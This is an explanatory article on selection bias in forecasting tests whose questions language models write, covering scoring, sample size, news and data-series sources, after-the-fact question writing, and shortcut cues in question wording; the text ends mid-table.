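# Selection Bias in Forecasting Tests Whose Questions Are Written by Language Models

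## What is being measured when a model writes the questions

A forecasting test measures how well a person or a computer system predicts events. The tester writes questions about the future, the forecaster answers each with a probability, and the tester later compares the probabilities with what happened. Researchers now run such tests on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and increasingly use language models to write the questions as well.

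A forecaster's score is an average over the questions in the test, which are not a random sample of all the questions someone could have asked. A model writes candidate questions from some source text, further model calls discard most of them, and a few more are dropped because no one can establish the answer. The question set is the questions that count toward the score. The target population is all the questions, written or not, about which the tester wants to draw a conclusion. Selection bias is a systematic difference between the two that comes from how people or models wrote, kept or dropped questions. When this bias is present, the score depends partly on which questions were selected.

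### A complete question

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a full example from a forecasting platform, a website where the public predicts events.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023? |
| Background | SpaceX has a launch licence for the rocket; a frozen valve stopped the attempt of 17 April |
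| Resolution rule | Yes if the rocket leaves the pad in one piece, under its own power, by 11:59 pm Eastern Time on 30 April |
| Opened | 17 April 2023 |
| Deadline | 30 April 2023 |
| Outcome | Yes, recorded on 20 April |

Most of the work goes into writing the resolution rule. Without it, two honest readers could disagree about whether a rocket that rose a few metres and broke apart had launched. Model-written questions have the same parts as human-written ones. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had a model ask whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would fly a second orbital mission between 15 October and 31 December 2025. They required the model to define every key term and to give a start date, a time zone and a source that would certainly exist on the resolution date.

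### Scoring the answers

The usual measure is the Brier score: the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, with Yes as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 70% costs 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

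The first term on the right is zero only when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest probability. The second term depends only on the question, so it remains even for a perfect forecaster. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. A tester can therefore lower everyone's Brier score by filling the set with questions whose answers are nearly certain, even if no forecaster improves.

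The base rate of a set is the share of its questions whose answer is Yes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a forecaster who knows only the base rate b and always predicts it gets a Brier score of b(1 − b). This forecast is a natural reference for the skill score, which is the fraction by which a forecaster improves on the reference's Brier score, or 1 − (forecaster's Brier score)/(reference's Brier score). A skill score of 1 is perfect, 0 is equal to the reference, and a negative score is worse than the reference.

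A Brier score also splits into parts:

Brier = calibration − refinement + uncertainty

Calibration and refinement are computed from forecasts sorted into bins of similar probability. Calibration is the average squared gap between the mean forecast in a bin and the share of Yes answers there, so a well-calibrated forecaster has a low score. Refinement is the average squared gap between each bin's share of Yes answers and the base rate b of the whole set. It is high when the forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. Both averages weight each bin by the number of forecasts in it. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), which depends only on the questions.

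Take five questions.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | Yes | 0.16 |
| B | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| C | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| D | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| E | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |

The squared differences sum to 0.55, so the Brier score is 0.11. The base rate is 0.2 and uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. There are two bins. At 0.6, half the answers were Yes; at 0.1, none were. Each bin misses by 0.1, which gives a calibration term of 0.01. Refinement is (2 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.2²)/5 = 0.06. The parts add up: 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.16 = 0.11. The skill score against the base rate is 1 − 0.11/0.16, or about 31%. (The sum is exact here because all forecasts within a bin are equal. With mixed bins it holds approximately.)

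The same arithmetic applies to the question set that Bosse and colleagues built, which had a base rate of 29.2% and hence an uncertainty of 0.207. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a calibration term of 0.013 and a refinement of 0.085, for a Brier score of 0.134 and a skill score of about 35%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest of the five models they tested, had a Brier score of 0.179 and a skill score of about 13%, and most of the gap between the two models came from refinement. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.149. The human crowd had the same score on the questions that Halawi and colleagues collected, but the two sets contain different questions, so the match is not evidence that GPT-5 forecasts as well as the crowd.

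### How many questions a test needs

Each question yields one Yes or No, which is very little information about a probability. Suppose a class of events truly has a 70% chance, one forecaster says 70% and another says 60%. When an event happens the better forecaster gains 0.07 on the other, and when it fails to happen the better forecaster loses 0.13. The average advantage is just 0.01 a question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of independent questions that a comparison requires, which in simplified form is

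n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²

Here δ is the average difference to detect, and v is the variance of the question-by-question difference in score. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the two forecasters above, v is 0.0084, so n is about 660. Halving δ would quadruple n. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point gap between two models on an ordinary test takes 969 questions.

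*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from the major forecasting platform Metaculus, reaches a similar conclusion by simulation. It compares a perfect forecaster, who always knows the true probability, with rivals whose forecasts contain random error. A rival whose forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still won about 24% of fifty-question contests. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance less than half the time. The simulated questions were independent, but real ones often aren't. For example, three of the five sample question titles that Bosse and colleagues list under elections concern the same state election in Bihar, India. Miller found that, on one reading test whose questions come in groups, accounting for the groups tripled the margin of error.

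Two recent contests show the difficulty. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals on the same 99 questions. The AI team trailed by 1.25 points on the platform's head-to-head scale, where zero means parity, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. Metaculus warned against calling this a tie because 99 questions were too few to establish one. In the summer contest, the professionals led by 0.26 points, and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, could not distinguish that gap from chance either.

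People struggle to supply questions in these numbers. When Metaculus launched its contests for AI forecasters in 2024, it planned 250 to 500 questions for each. FutureSearch, the company where Bosse and colleagues work, says in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* that telling a good forecaster from a great one takes more than a thousand hard questions. A person with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average to establish one outcome carefully. At that rate, establishing the outcomes of the 1,499 questions in the company's set would take about 325 hours, not including the time to write them. Professionally written questions can also turn out to be unusable, and Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its own.

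### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the model forecasts events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot leak, but the tester may wait months for results. Researchers therefore often run a backtest instead, using events already decided and restricting the forecaster to earlier information. Halawi and colleagues chose up to five dates while each question was open, searched a news archive for articles published before each date, and gave a model only those articles. Current backtests are similar. For example, *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs the model to treat the forecast date as today and ignore any memory of how the event turned out.

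An instruction cannot erase what a model learned in training, so backtests use questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data supposedly contains nothing. This date is not a strict limit, because developers publish it to warn users about stale answers, and some collect further training material afterwards. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It reported no meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a visit. A model's release date is a firmer limit, as long as the developer does not later add news to the model's standing instructions.

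Cutoffs also explain much of the short history of these question sets. The first, ForecastQA in 2021, used paid online workers to write questions from news articles. Autocast followed in 2022 with questions from human forecasting tournaments. Newer models were soon trained on data from after 2022, so Halawi and colleagues had to collect new tournament questions. In 2024, Dai, Teehan and Ren (in a test called Daily Oracle) and Paleka and co-authors used models to write questions from news reports. *ForecastBench*, by Karger and colleagues, used 1,000 automatically generated questions that had no known answer when forecasters submitted. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a model that drafts up to three questions from each article in a news archive, partly because any fixed set loses value as cutoffs advance. Metaculus' *MiniBench*, a live contest that restarts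 every two weeks, has since used automated questions too, "at the cost of some question quality".

### When the set misleads

Miller's formulas rest on an assumption: the questions are random draws from a much larger, unseen population. Model-written sets break it. Let sᵢ be the score a forecaster would get on average on question i, and πᵢ the chance that question i enters the set. Over many runs of the same procedure, the average score comes to roughly

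Σπᵢsᵢ / Σπᵢ

The tester wants the plain average of sᵢ over the target population. Subtracting that from the weighted average leaves

bias = Cov(π, s) / mean(π)

which is the covariance between a question's chance of entry and the forecaster's score on it, divided by the average chance of entry. A procedure may favour politics over sport heavily without harm, provided the forecaster does equally well on both. The score misleads when entry and performance are related. Since low Brier scores are good, a procedure that favours questions with low scores flatters the forecaster.

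Suppose the five questions above are the target population, and a filter discards C, D and E as too easy. The Brier score on the remaining two is 0.26. Their base rate is one half, so the reference score is 0.25. Skill falls from 31% to −4%, even though the forecasts are the same.

Survey statisticians have a version of this for any one sample, which goes back to work by Meng in 2018. As *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) sets it out, the error of a sample average is

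ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

where n is the size of the sample, N the size of the population and σ the spread of values in the population. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation between a unit's value and whether it got into the sample. Random sampling makes ρ zero on average. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) shows how much damage a tiny correlation can do. In polling data on the 2016 US presidential election, ρ for support for Donald Trump was about −0.005, and 2.3 million responses were worth no more than about 400 from a true random sample.

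The same calculation applies to questions. If a set held 1,000 of a million possible questions, a correlation of 0.005 would make it about as accurate as a random sample of 40. Nobody can compute the actual correlation for a forecasting test, because there are no scores for the questions that were never written. But the formula shows that adding ten thousand questions from the same procedure would shrink the reported margin of error and leave the bias about the same, as long as the target population is far larger. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) repeats Meng's warning that more data makes us surer of a wrong answer.

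Comparisons between forecasters are somewhat safer than absolute scores. When two forecasters answer the same set, the bias in the gap between their scores depends on how a question's chance of entering the set relates to the difference in their scores on it. An effect that shifts both scores equally therefore cancels, but the gap is biased if one forecaster is relatively better at the kind of question the procedure favours.

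All of this assumes a stated target, and testers have conflicting aims for a question set. Bosse and colleagues want performance to be a valid proxy for real-world forecasting. They also want to avoid questions that are nearly certain or so easy that all forecasters score alike, although plenty of real-world forecasting concerns nearly certain events. A set tilted toward hard questions can be good for ranking strong forecasters but poor for estimating how often they will be right at work.

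### Where questions enter and drop out

A model writes each question from a seed, which is a text, data series or event listing. Events that no seed mentions have almost no chance of becoming questions. The model chooses what to ask about the seed and how to word it, and someone then checks the wording for clues to the answer, which removes or alters some candidates. Verifiers, which are model calls that judge each candidate, decide whether it stays, and a search for duplicates follows. FutureSearch's system went from 2,500 seeds to 14,073 candidates and kept 1,499, about one in nine. The deadline also affects the likely answer, since the same event can be likely by next year and unlikely by next month. Finally, a person or a model records the outcome. If the answer can't be found, the question is dropped or, worse, kept with a wrong answer.

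## Choosing the material from which questions are written

Bosse and colleagues found it hard to generate questions by asking a model for them without a seed, though that would be the quickest method. Models tended to propose topics that were too broad for a precise question or had drifted away from current events. The proposals also became repetitive unless someone put a lot of work into prompting for variety. Direct evidence on repetition is scarce, and this is a remark from people who built a system, who did not report how often it happened.

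Repeated questions about the same event make a test narrower and also less informative, because their outcomes tend to be correlated. Testers therefore give the model a seed, a piece of source material to write from. The seed limits what a question can be about, so the coverage of the source material matters more than the model's habits.

Most of the large machine-written question sets are based on news. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) describes Daily Oracle, whose questions come from five American outlets: CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) built OpenForesight, a set of open-ended questions for training forecasting models, from daily reports of world events. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) applied a refined version of that method to Al Jazeera. Two live tests rely on other material. *ForecastBench* combines questions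 from data series with questions that people wrote on forecasting platforms. FutureX uses questions about scheduled events, and its current questions appear in *Futurex Online*.

| Question set | Source material | Size | Written before or after the outcome | Answer format | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle (Dai and colleagues) | Five US news outlets | 31,510 for 2020–2024, with more added daily | After | True/false and multiple choice | Varies with the age of the forecaster's information |
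| *ForecastBench* | Five data sources and four forecasting platforms | 500 per round, every two weeks | Before | Yes/no | 7 days to 10 years for data series in the original design |
| Bosse and colleagues | World news and forecasts for large US companies | 1,499 | Before | Yes/no | Up to about ten weeks |
| FutureSim (Goel and colleagues) | Al Jazeera | 330 | After | Short free-text answer | Up to about three months |
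| FutureX (*Futurex Online*) | Scheduled events | Renewed continually | Before | Mixed, including multiple choice | About a week |

FutureSearch has since released a second set, BTF-2, with 1,417 yes/no questions written before the outcome, mainly on geopolitics, regulation and economics. Source material can be much narrower than in any of these sets. Dai and colleagues mention an earlier set, TLB-forecast, whose 6,604 questions cover only cooperation and conflict among Middle Eastern countries between 2015 and 2022.

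### How an event gets into the news seeds

A question set based on news articles selects several times over for salience, the amount of attention an event attracts. First, a journalist has to write about the event. Paleka and colleagues point out that the news favours things that happen and seldom mentions dull things that everyone correctly expected not to happen.

The tester must then be able to collect the article. Daily Oracle and FutureSim rely on Common Crawl News, a public archive of news pages that an automated program gathers from the web. Publishers can opt out, and those that do contribute no seeds, however good their reporting. Goel and colleagues chose Al Jazeera because it was the best source they found with many freely accessible articles in the archive. Their forecasters could search 7.36 million articles from 141 outlets, but all 330 questions came from Al Jazeera. They consider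 the resulting topics more representative of important events than those on prediction markets. That may be right, but an international broadcaster based in Qatar will not pick the same events as an American business channel.

Finally, someone or something has to choose the article. Dai and colleagues collected about 1.25 million English-language articles from 2019 to 2024, or roughly 570 a day. For each day from 2020 they took three articles at random and three from the day's hot topics, the stories with the most coverage. If m of the day's M articles concern an event, the chance that at least one of the three random picks lands on it is about

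1 − (1 − m/M)³

With M at 570, an event has a 0.5% chance if it produced one article and a 27% chance if it produced 57. The larger event would probably also take one of the three hot-topic places. If it takes exactly one, it supplies an average of 1.3 of the day's six articles, counting both routes, while the smaller event supplies about 0.005. The larger event has 57 times the coverage but about 250 times the expected number of seeds. An event with no accessible article has no chance, and reweighting the finished set by topic cannot add it.

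The model may write up to four questions from each article, so the imbalance in the articles carries over to the question set as groups of related questions. The imbalance also persists from day to day. Dai and colleagues counted how often each word had appeared over the previous 100 days and compared that with its chance of appearing the next day. The relationship was nearly linear and accounted for 84% of the variation for words in article titles and 98–99% for words in the questions. A question set that grows with the daily news therefore keeps returning to the same ongoing stories.

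Salience biases a score only if forecasters do better or worse on well-covered events. *Forecast-Dojo* offers evidence that they do better, but the evidence is indirect because the test excluded events with little news coverage. Research tools, including a searchable news archive, improved the Brier score of all 12 models tested, and the models' forecasts improved most on dates when they had recorded more new evidence. If news helps this much, a question set made of heavily reported events will probably overstate how well a model forecasts the obscure events its users care about. The bias could also run the other way, because journalists write a lot about contests whose outcome is uncertain.

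### What one fortnight of news produced

Bosse and colleagues cast a wider net than five outlets. Of their 2,500 seeds, 1,800 were articles found through GDELT, a project that catalogues news events around the world, and 200 came from Media Cloud, another news collection. They sampled GDELT for variety in geography and type of event, with no filter for topic. The other 500 seeds were the reasoning behind long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 index of large US firms. After the verifiers and the search for duplicates had removed most candidates, the 1,499 remaining questions fell into these groups:

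| Topic | Share | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory and policy actions | 22.5% | 337 |
| US government policy | 12.6% | 189 |
| The economy and markets | 11.7% | 176 |
| Diplomacy and international security | 11.2% | 168 |
| Investigations and court cases | 10.0% | 150 |
| Diplomacy over the Gaza war | 8.1% | 121 |
| Forecasts about sport and politics | 6.5% | 97 |
| Hurricanes and other extreme weather | 5.6% | 84 |
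| Oversight of Iran's nuclear programme | 4.1% | 61 |
| Space launches and their regulation | 3.9% | 58 |
| COP30 climate talks | 1.9% | 29 |
| Elections and other votes | 1.9% | 29 |

An algorithm grouped the questions by similarity of wording and a model named the groups, so the boundaries are loose. "Regulatory and policy actions" could cover anything from drug approvals to bank rules. Still, the topics clearly reflect when the questions were written. Bosse and colleagues generated them between 27 September and 2 October 2025, and the GDELT articles covered events of the preceding two weeks. Gaza and Iran together account for 12% of the questions. Another 84 questions are about hurricanes and extreme weather, and the same procedure run in February would probably have produced fewer. Science and technology have no group of their own apart from space launches, which Bosse and colleagues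 attribute to the news seeds.

The concentration also affects the margin of error, because a breakthrough or a collapse in the Gaza talks could settle many of the 121 questions at once. Bosse and colleagues checked for near-copies by drawing 15 random pairs from each group and having a model rate their similarity. It rated 70% of the pairs completely different and 2% quite similar, and found no duplicates. This is good evidence that the questions are not mostly copies of one another, but the check could easily miss a moderate number of copies. If one question in ten had a duplicate in its own group, drawing 15 pairs per group would still find none about 78% of the time. Two questions can also differ in wording and subject but depend on the same negotiation.

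### Subjects that disappear

How much news coverage a subject gets can depend on the outcome being forecast. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a company that shuts down in the first quarter of 2025. Journalists then write less about it, so a model that later writes questions from the year's news has few articles about the company to use. In 2024 a tester could sensibly have asked what the company's revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero dollars. A question set written afterwards is unlikely to include that question. Finance researchers call this survivorship bias, because a study of the funds that still exist leaves out the ones that failed.

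Suppose that ten of 100 firms close early in the year, and 54 of the 90 survivors report higher revenue in the third quarter than a year before. A forecaster who ignores the possibility of closure gives every firm a 60% chance of higher revenue. On questions about the survivors, these forecasts are perfectly calibrated and get a Brier score of 0.24. Across all 100 firms, only 54% of the answers are Yes, and the score is 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A backtest that includes only survivors therefore misses the forecaster's one serious mistake, which is ignoring closure.

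Choosing seeds before the outcome is known avoids this bias. Bosse and colleagues took a seed for every company in the S&P 500 in September 2025, so a firm that collapsed in November could still have had questions in the set. Their list still has an earlier survivorship bias, because companies enter the index only after they have become large. A tester would therefore learn little from it about how well a model predicts the fortunes of start-ups.

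### Data series and templates

A data series is an obvious remedy for both salience and survivorship because it continues through uneventful months. ACLED, a database of political violence and protest around the world, has figures even for quiet countries. *ForecastBench* turns these figures into questions by filling in the blanks in a fixed sentence. In one template, the question is whether the number of protests in a country, such as Niger, will rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a given date. With 200 countries and five kinds of event, one template would give 1,000 questions.

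ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,402 usable questions in ForecastBench's 2024 question bank, just over half. Yahoo Finance supplied 509, Wikipedia 428, the US economic database FRED 166, and the statistics collection DBnomics 52. The rest came from forecasting platforms. Questions on security and defence made up 52% of the bank, and questions on environment and energy made up 1.5%.

Each round, however, uses only a sample of the bank. The original design took equal numbers of questions from each of the nine sources and spread them as evenly as possible over topics within each source. Half of the 1,000 questions in a round were single questions (the rest were pairs of them), so an equal share was about 55 per source. An ACLED question then had about a 1.7% chance of entering a round, while nearly every DBnomics question, such as one about the temperature at a French weather station, would get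 in. This rule keeps the conflict database from dominating the test, but few forecasters, if any, work on conflict counts, share prices and French weather in equal parts.

The present make-up is simpler. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes rounds from autumn 2025 with 250 questions from data series and 250 from platforms, and the overall score gives the two halves equal weight. The nine sources had not changed by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute, which runs the test, planned to update the data-series questions in autumn 2026.

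Data series over-represent whatever someone already counts regularly, and they miss one-off events almost entirely. Many of the questions are also close to routine. One from September 2025 was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. Bosse and colleagues object that recurring data produce highly correlated or relatively trivial questions, which is partly an argument for their own method. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that models may have an advantage on such questions, because answering them largely involves looking up figures and finding how often something has happened before.

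Developers can also prepare for fixed templates. Good Judgment makes this point in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* about the comparison with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters were new to the data-series questions when they answered them in 2024, while AI teams in 2026 know the sources and can build systems for them. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but AI teams do have this advantage. AI systems matched the superforecasters on data-series questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported that a named AI system ranked above them on platform questions.

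### Calendars

A calendar of scheduled events gives the tester both a subject for each question and the date when its answer will be known. In August 2026, *Futurex Online* had questions about the UK inflation figure for July, the US weather agency's September temperature outlook for New Mexico, and a total in a baseball game between the Braves and the Twins. The forecaster answered the inflation question by choosing among ranges such as 2.5% to 2.8%.

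Taking questions from a calendar of scheduled events is convenient for a live test because an answer almost always arrives, it arrives on time, and an event's place on the calendar does not depend on how it turns out. But a calendar lists only planned events, such as statistical releases, company results and matches. It leaves out coups, bank failures and sudden resignations. A model could do well on such a set and still be poor at judging whether something unexpected is about to happen, which is often why people want a forecast. Short horizons make this problem worse, because a figure due to be published within a week often differs little from the last one.

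### Questions that people wrote

It would be natural to treat human-written questions as the neutral standard against which to judge machine-written ones. They have strong skews of their own. On a prediction market, such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. Manifold works in a similar way with play money, and Metaculus collects forecasts without trading. The questions that *ForecastBench* took from the three in 2024 had little in common:

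| Topic | Polymarket (914) | Manifold (372) | Metaculus (722) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 51% | 17% | 2% |
| Politics and governance | 21% | 4% | 18% |
| Economics and business | 17% | 3% | 8% |
| Arts and recreation | 7% | 11% | 1% |
| Science and technology | 2% | 18% | 24% |
| Security and defence | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| Environment and energy | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Healthcare and biology | Under 1% | 2% | 10% |
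| Other | Under 1% | 41% | 17% |

These shares cover only the questions ForecastBench selected. It favours questions with a lot of human activity, on the view that they tend to be better written, so the platforms' full listings may look different. Still, a model tested on the selected Polymarket questions would face a sports question half the time, while one tested on the Metaculus questions would see hardly any.

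People who write forecasting questions also tend to choose salient topics. Good Judgment Open promises that its public forecasting challenge, *In the News 2026*, will include questions about politics, business, sport "and anything else trending in the media". In December 2025 the site listed 148 questions tagged business, 43 sports, 13 health and 5 environment (a question can carry several tags). Paleka and colleagues add that platforms lean toward topics that competitive forecasters find interesting. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus have just "a small sample of general-interest questions", so someone facing a particular decision will often find nothing relevant.

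Testers then select again from what the platforms offer. *Forecast-Dojo* uses 1,568 Polymarket events, each of which was open to trading for more than a week, attracted enough trading on most days, and had enough news coverage to support an informed forecast. It excludes events whose market prices already implied a nearly certain result. The set therefore leaves out events that the public ignored, much as Daily Oracle does. News sources and prediction platforms also overlap on major news stories. Some of FutureSim's questions from Al Jazeera, including one on the Super Bowl, had matching markets on Polymarket.

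Traders can be nearly certain of the answer to a heavily traded question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed more than 423,000 forecasts on ForecastBench's platform questions and found that half of the questions had a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Good Judgment notes that other platform questions are really about data series, such as the price of a commodity on a certain day or the number of casualties in a continuing war. So the platform half of ForecastBench contains fewer questions about novel events than its description suggests.

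Human-written sets can also lean toward No. Bosse and colleagues put the base rate of Metaculus' yes/no questions at about 30%, almost the same as in their own machine-written set. Human-written sets are also uneven over time. Dai and colleagues criticise FreshBench, a set of 2,769 questions from Good Judgment Open, for having few early questions, a changing mix from one period to the next, and a high proportion of low-quality questions that filtering then removes. This unevenness makes it hard to tell whether a model's accuracy changed or the questions did. Dai and colleagues were promoting a rival set, but drawing the same number of articles every day does have the advantage of providing a steady supply of questions.

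### How the mix can decide the ranking

The scores of three models in ForecastBench's first round show how much can depend on the choice of source. All three models had the same instructions, and their prompts for platform questions included the crowd's forecast. The last column weights the two kinds of question by the number of forecasts scored, which was 5,492 for data-series questions and 897 for platform questions.

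| Model | Data series | Platforms | Equal weights | Weighted by number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.169 | 0.078 | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| GPT-4o | 0.186 | 0.069 | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.162 | 0.106 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

Lower scores are better, so Gemini leads on data series, GPT-4o leads on platform questions, and Claude leads on the official ranking, which weights the two equally. Giving every forecast the same weight would put Gemini first, but by a margin small enough to be chance. Claude stays ahead of the other two when data series carry between about 35% and 80% of the weight. Below that range GPT-4o comes first, and above it Gemini does.

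## Writing questions before or after the outcome is known

The same event can lead to questions written before or after their outcomes are known. Suppose two companies announce that they have agreed to merge. A tester can have a language model read the announcement and write a question about whether the merger will close by September, then wait for the answer. The model can also write a question about whether the companies will agree to merge, worded as though the announcement had not happened yet, and the tester already has the answer.

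Backtests need many questions with known outcomes, so it is tempting to write them after the event. This was done before today's chatbots existed. For *ForecastQA* (2020), paid workers worded questions as if the source article had not yet appeared and made up the wrong options for multiple-choice questions. In Daily Oracle, language models write both the questions and the wrong options.

### How Daily Oracle turns an article into questions

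Dai and colleagues describe four steps.

1. A model summarises the article, concentrating on events that were new on the publication date. Articles without a new event drop out. The publication date then serves as the date on which the question resolves.
2. A stronger model writes two true/false questions and two multiple-choice questions, with answers. Its instructions require the answer Yes for the first true/false question and No for the second.
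3. The stronger model rereads the article along with each multiple-choice question and its answer, and writes three wrong options.
4. The cheaper model from the first step scores each question on seven criteria, such as whether the answer is accurate, whether the topic is of public interest, and whether anyone could have known the answer before the article appeared. Each criterion is worth up to two points, and a question needs at least 13 of the 14.

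Six articles a day could yield 24 questions, and an average of 17.2 a day reached the final set. When Dai and colleagues gave models the source article, accuracy approached 90%, so most of the recorded answers probably match the articles.

That check can't show whether anyone could have forecast the answer, or whether there was anything to forecast. One sample question is about how many US states the path of the April 2024 solar eclipse would cross, which astronomers had worked out long before. Dai and colleagues also had four people score 60 questions on the seven criteria. The four raters agreed barely more often than chance on whether the answer could have been known before publication (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

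### Events nobody would have asked about

One Daily Oracle question is whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. The answer is Yes. A body was found there at 5:10 pm on 7 November, according to *Unidentified body discovered in garbage can on Detroit's east side* (Carr, 2024). Carr's outlet is not one of Daily Oracle's five, so the question probably came from another report of the same event. Before that afternoon, nobody had a reason to ask about this block rather than any other in Detroit. The question still scored at least 13 out of 14 in the filter.

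Paleka and colleagues, who found the question, list two more whose answer was Yes. One was whether a co-worker of Ronald Silver II would describe unsafe conditions at Baltimore's public works department during a news conference on 25 November 2024. The other was whether a recall of apple juice over arsenic would grow to cover several brands and 133,500 cases. All three questions combine several details, and each added detail makes the event less likely, so a sensible forecaster would have answered No.

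Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of Daily Oracle's questions are over-specific in this way. They call the estimate subjective, and it may be too high. Dai and colleagues print eight sample questions, and people could easily have asked several of them in advance, such as what Google's Pixel 8a phone would cost. But researchers tend to print their better examples, so these eight may not be typical.

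Requiring some questions to have No answers creates a different problem. An article mostly reports things that happened, so the model has to invent something that didn't, and the easiest way is to change a detail. One sample question is whether the key prosecution witness in the New York hush money trial would be someone other than Michael Cohen. People rarely word a forecast like that unless they already know the witness is Cohen.

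A multiple-choice question can also reveal that an event took place. When the question is who will go on the injured list before the New York Mets' game on 29 May 2024, the forecaster learns that somebody will. The same can happen with questions that have short free-text answers, the format described in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. These questions don't need a quota of Yes answers or invented wrong options, but each is still written from an article that reports the outcome, so its wording can reveal the answer.

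*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) slightly altered some of its news-based questions to produce similar ones with the opposite answer. Paleka and colleagues call this an incomplete fix.

### Rare events in a balanced set

Let p be the natural chance of an event, meaning the probability that a well-informed person would have given it beforehand. Let a be the chance that the writer produces a question about the event if it happens, and b the chance if it does not. Among the questions that enter the set, the odds of a Yes are

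p/(1 − p) × a/b

If the question writer knows no more than the forecaster, an event is equally likely to get a question whether or not it goes on to happen (a = b), so the odds in the question set match the natural odds. If the writer works from reports of what happened, events that happened are far more likely to get a question than events that didn't (a is far larger than b).

Suppose every question in a set describes an event with a natural chance of 1 in 1,000, and the instructions require half the answers to be Yes. Then a/b is 999, meaning the writer was 999 times as likely to ask about an event that happened as about one that did not. The table compares three forecasters who each give every question the same probability.

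| Forecast | Brier score if every such event became a question | Brier score on the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.290 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The balanced set reverses the ranking, because the forecaster who knows the true chance gets a Brier score of about 0.50, twice as bad as the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Accuracy, which Daily Oracle reports instead of Brier scores, has the same problem. A forecaster who sensibly answers No to every unlikely event would be right half the time, no better than guessing at random.

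A forecaster who knows how the tester built the set can get a Brier score well below 0.25 if the wording shows which questions began as news reports and which began as altered details. Suppose the forecaster can tell the two apart 80% of the time and answers 80% or 20% accordingly. The Brier score is then 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, for a skill score of 36%. On FutureSearch's questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a skill score of about 35% after another model had researched each one on the web. The two sets are not comparable in difficulty, but the example shows that a forecaster can get a respectable skill score without knowing anything about the events.

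Real question sets are less extreme than this, because some events that journalists report had a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. Researchers can measure how much the wording of real questions reveals about the outcome.

### Guessing from the question alone

A shortcut is a feature of a question's wording or construction that predicts its answer without any reasoning about the event. To look for shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained a weak forecaster, a small language model from 2021 called DeBERTa, to predict answers from the questions alone, with no news articles. For yes/no questions, they first balanced the answers so that always giving the same answer would be right 50% of the time. For multiple-choice questions, the model saw the options and picked a letter. They trained it on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, so that it couldn't learn about an event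 from questions written afterwards.

The model reached about 80% accuracy on Daily Oracle, but Paleka and colleagues are inconsistent about which questions this figure describes. Their main text gives over 80% for the yes/no questions, and their appendix gives up to 80% for the four-choice questions. The difference matters because guessing gets 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on four-choice ones. The table therefore shows both readings, and its last column rescales accuracy so that guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

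| Question set | Accuracy from guessing | DeBERTa's accuracy | Progress from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Oracle, if four-choice | 25% | 80% | 73% |
| Daily Oracle, if yes/no | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Daily Oracle method, rebuilt (four-choice) | 25% | 55% | 40% |
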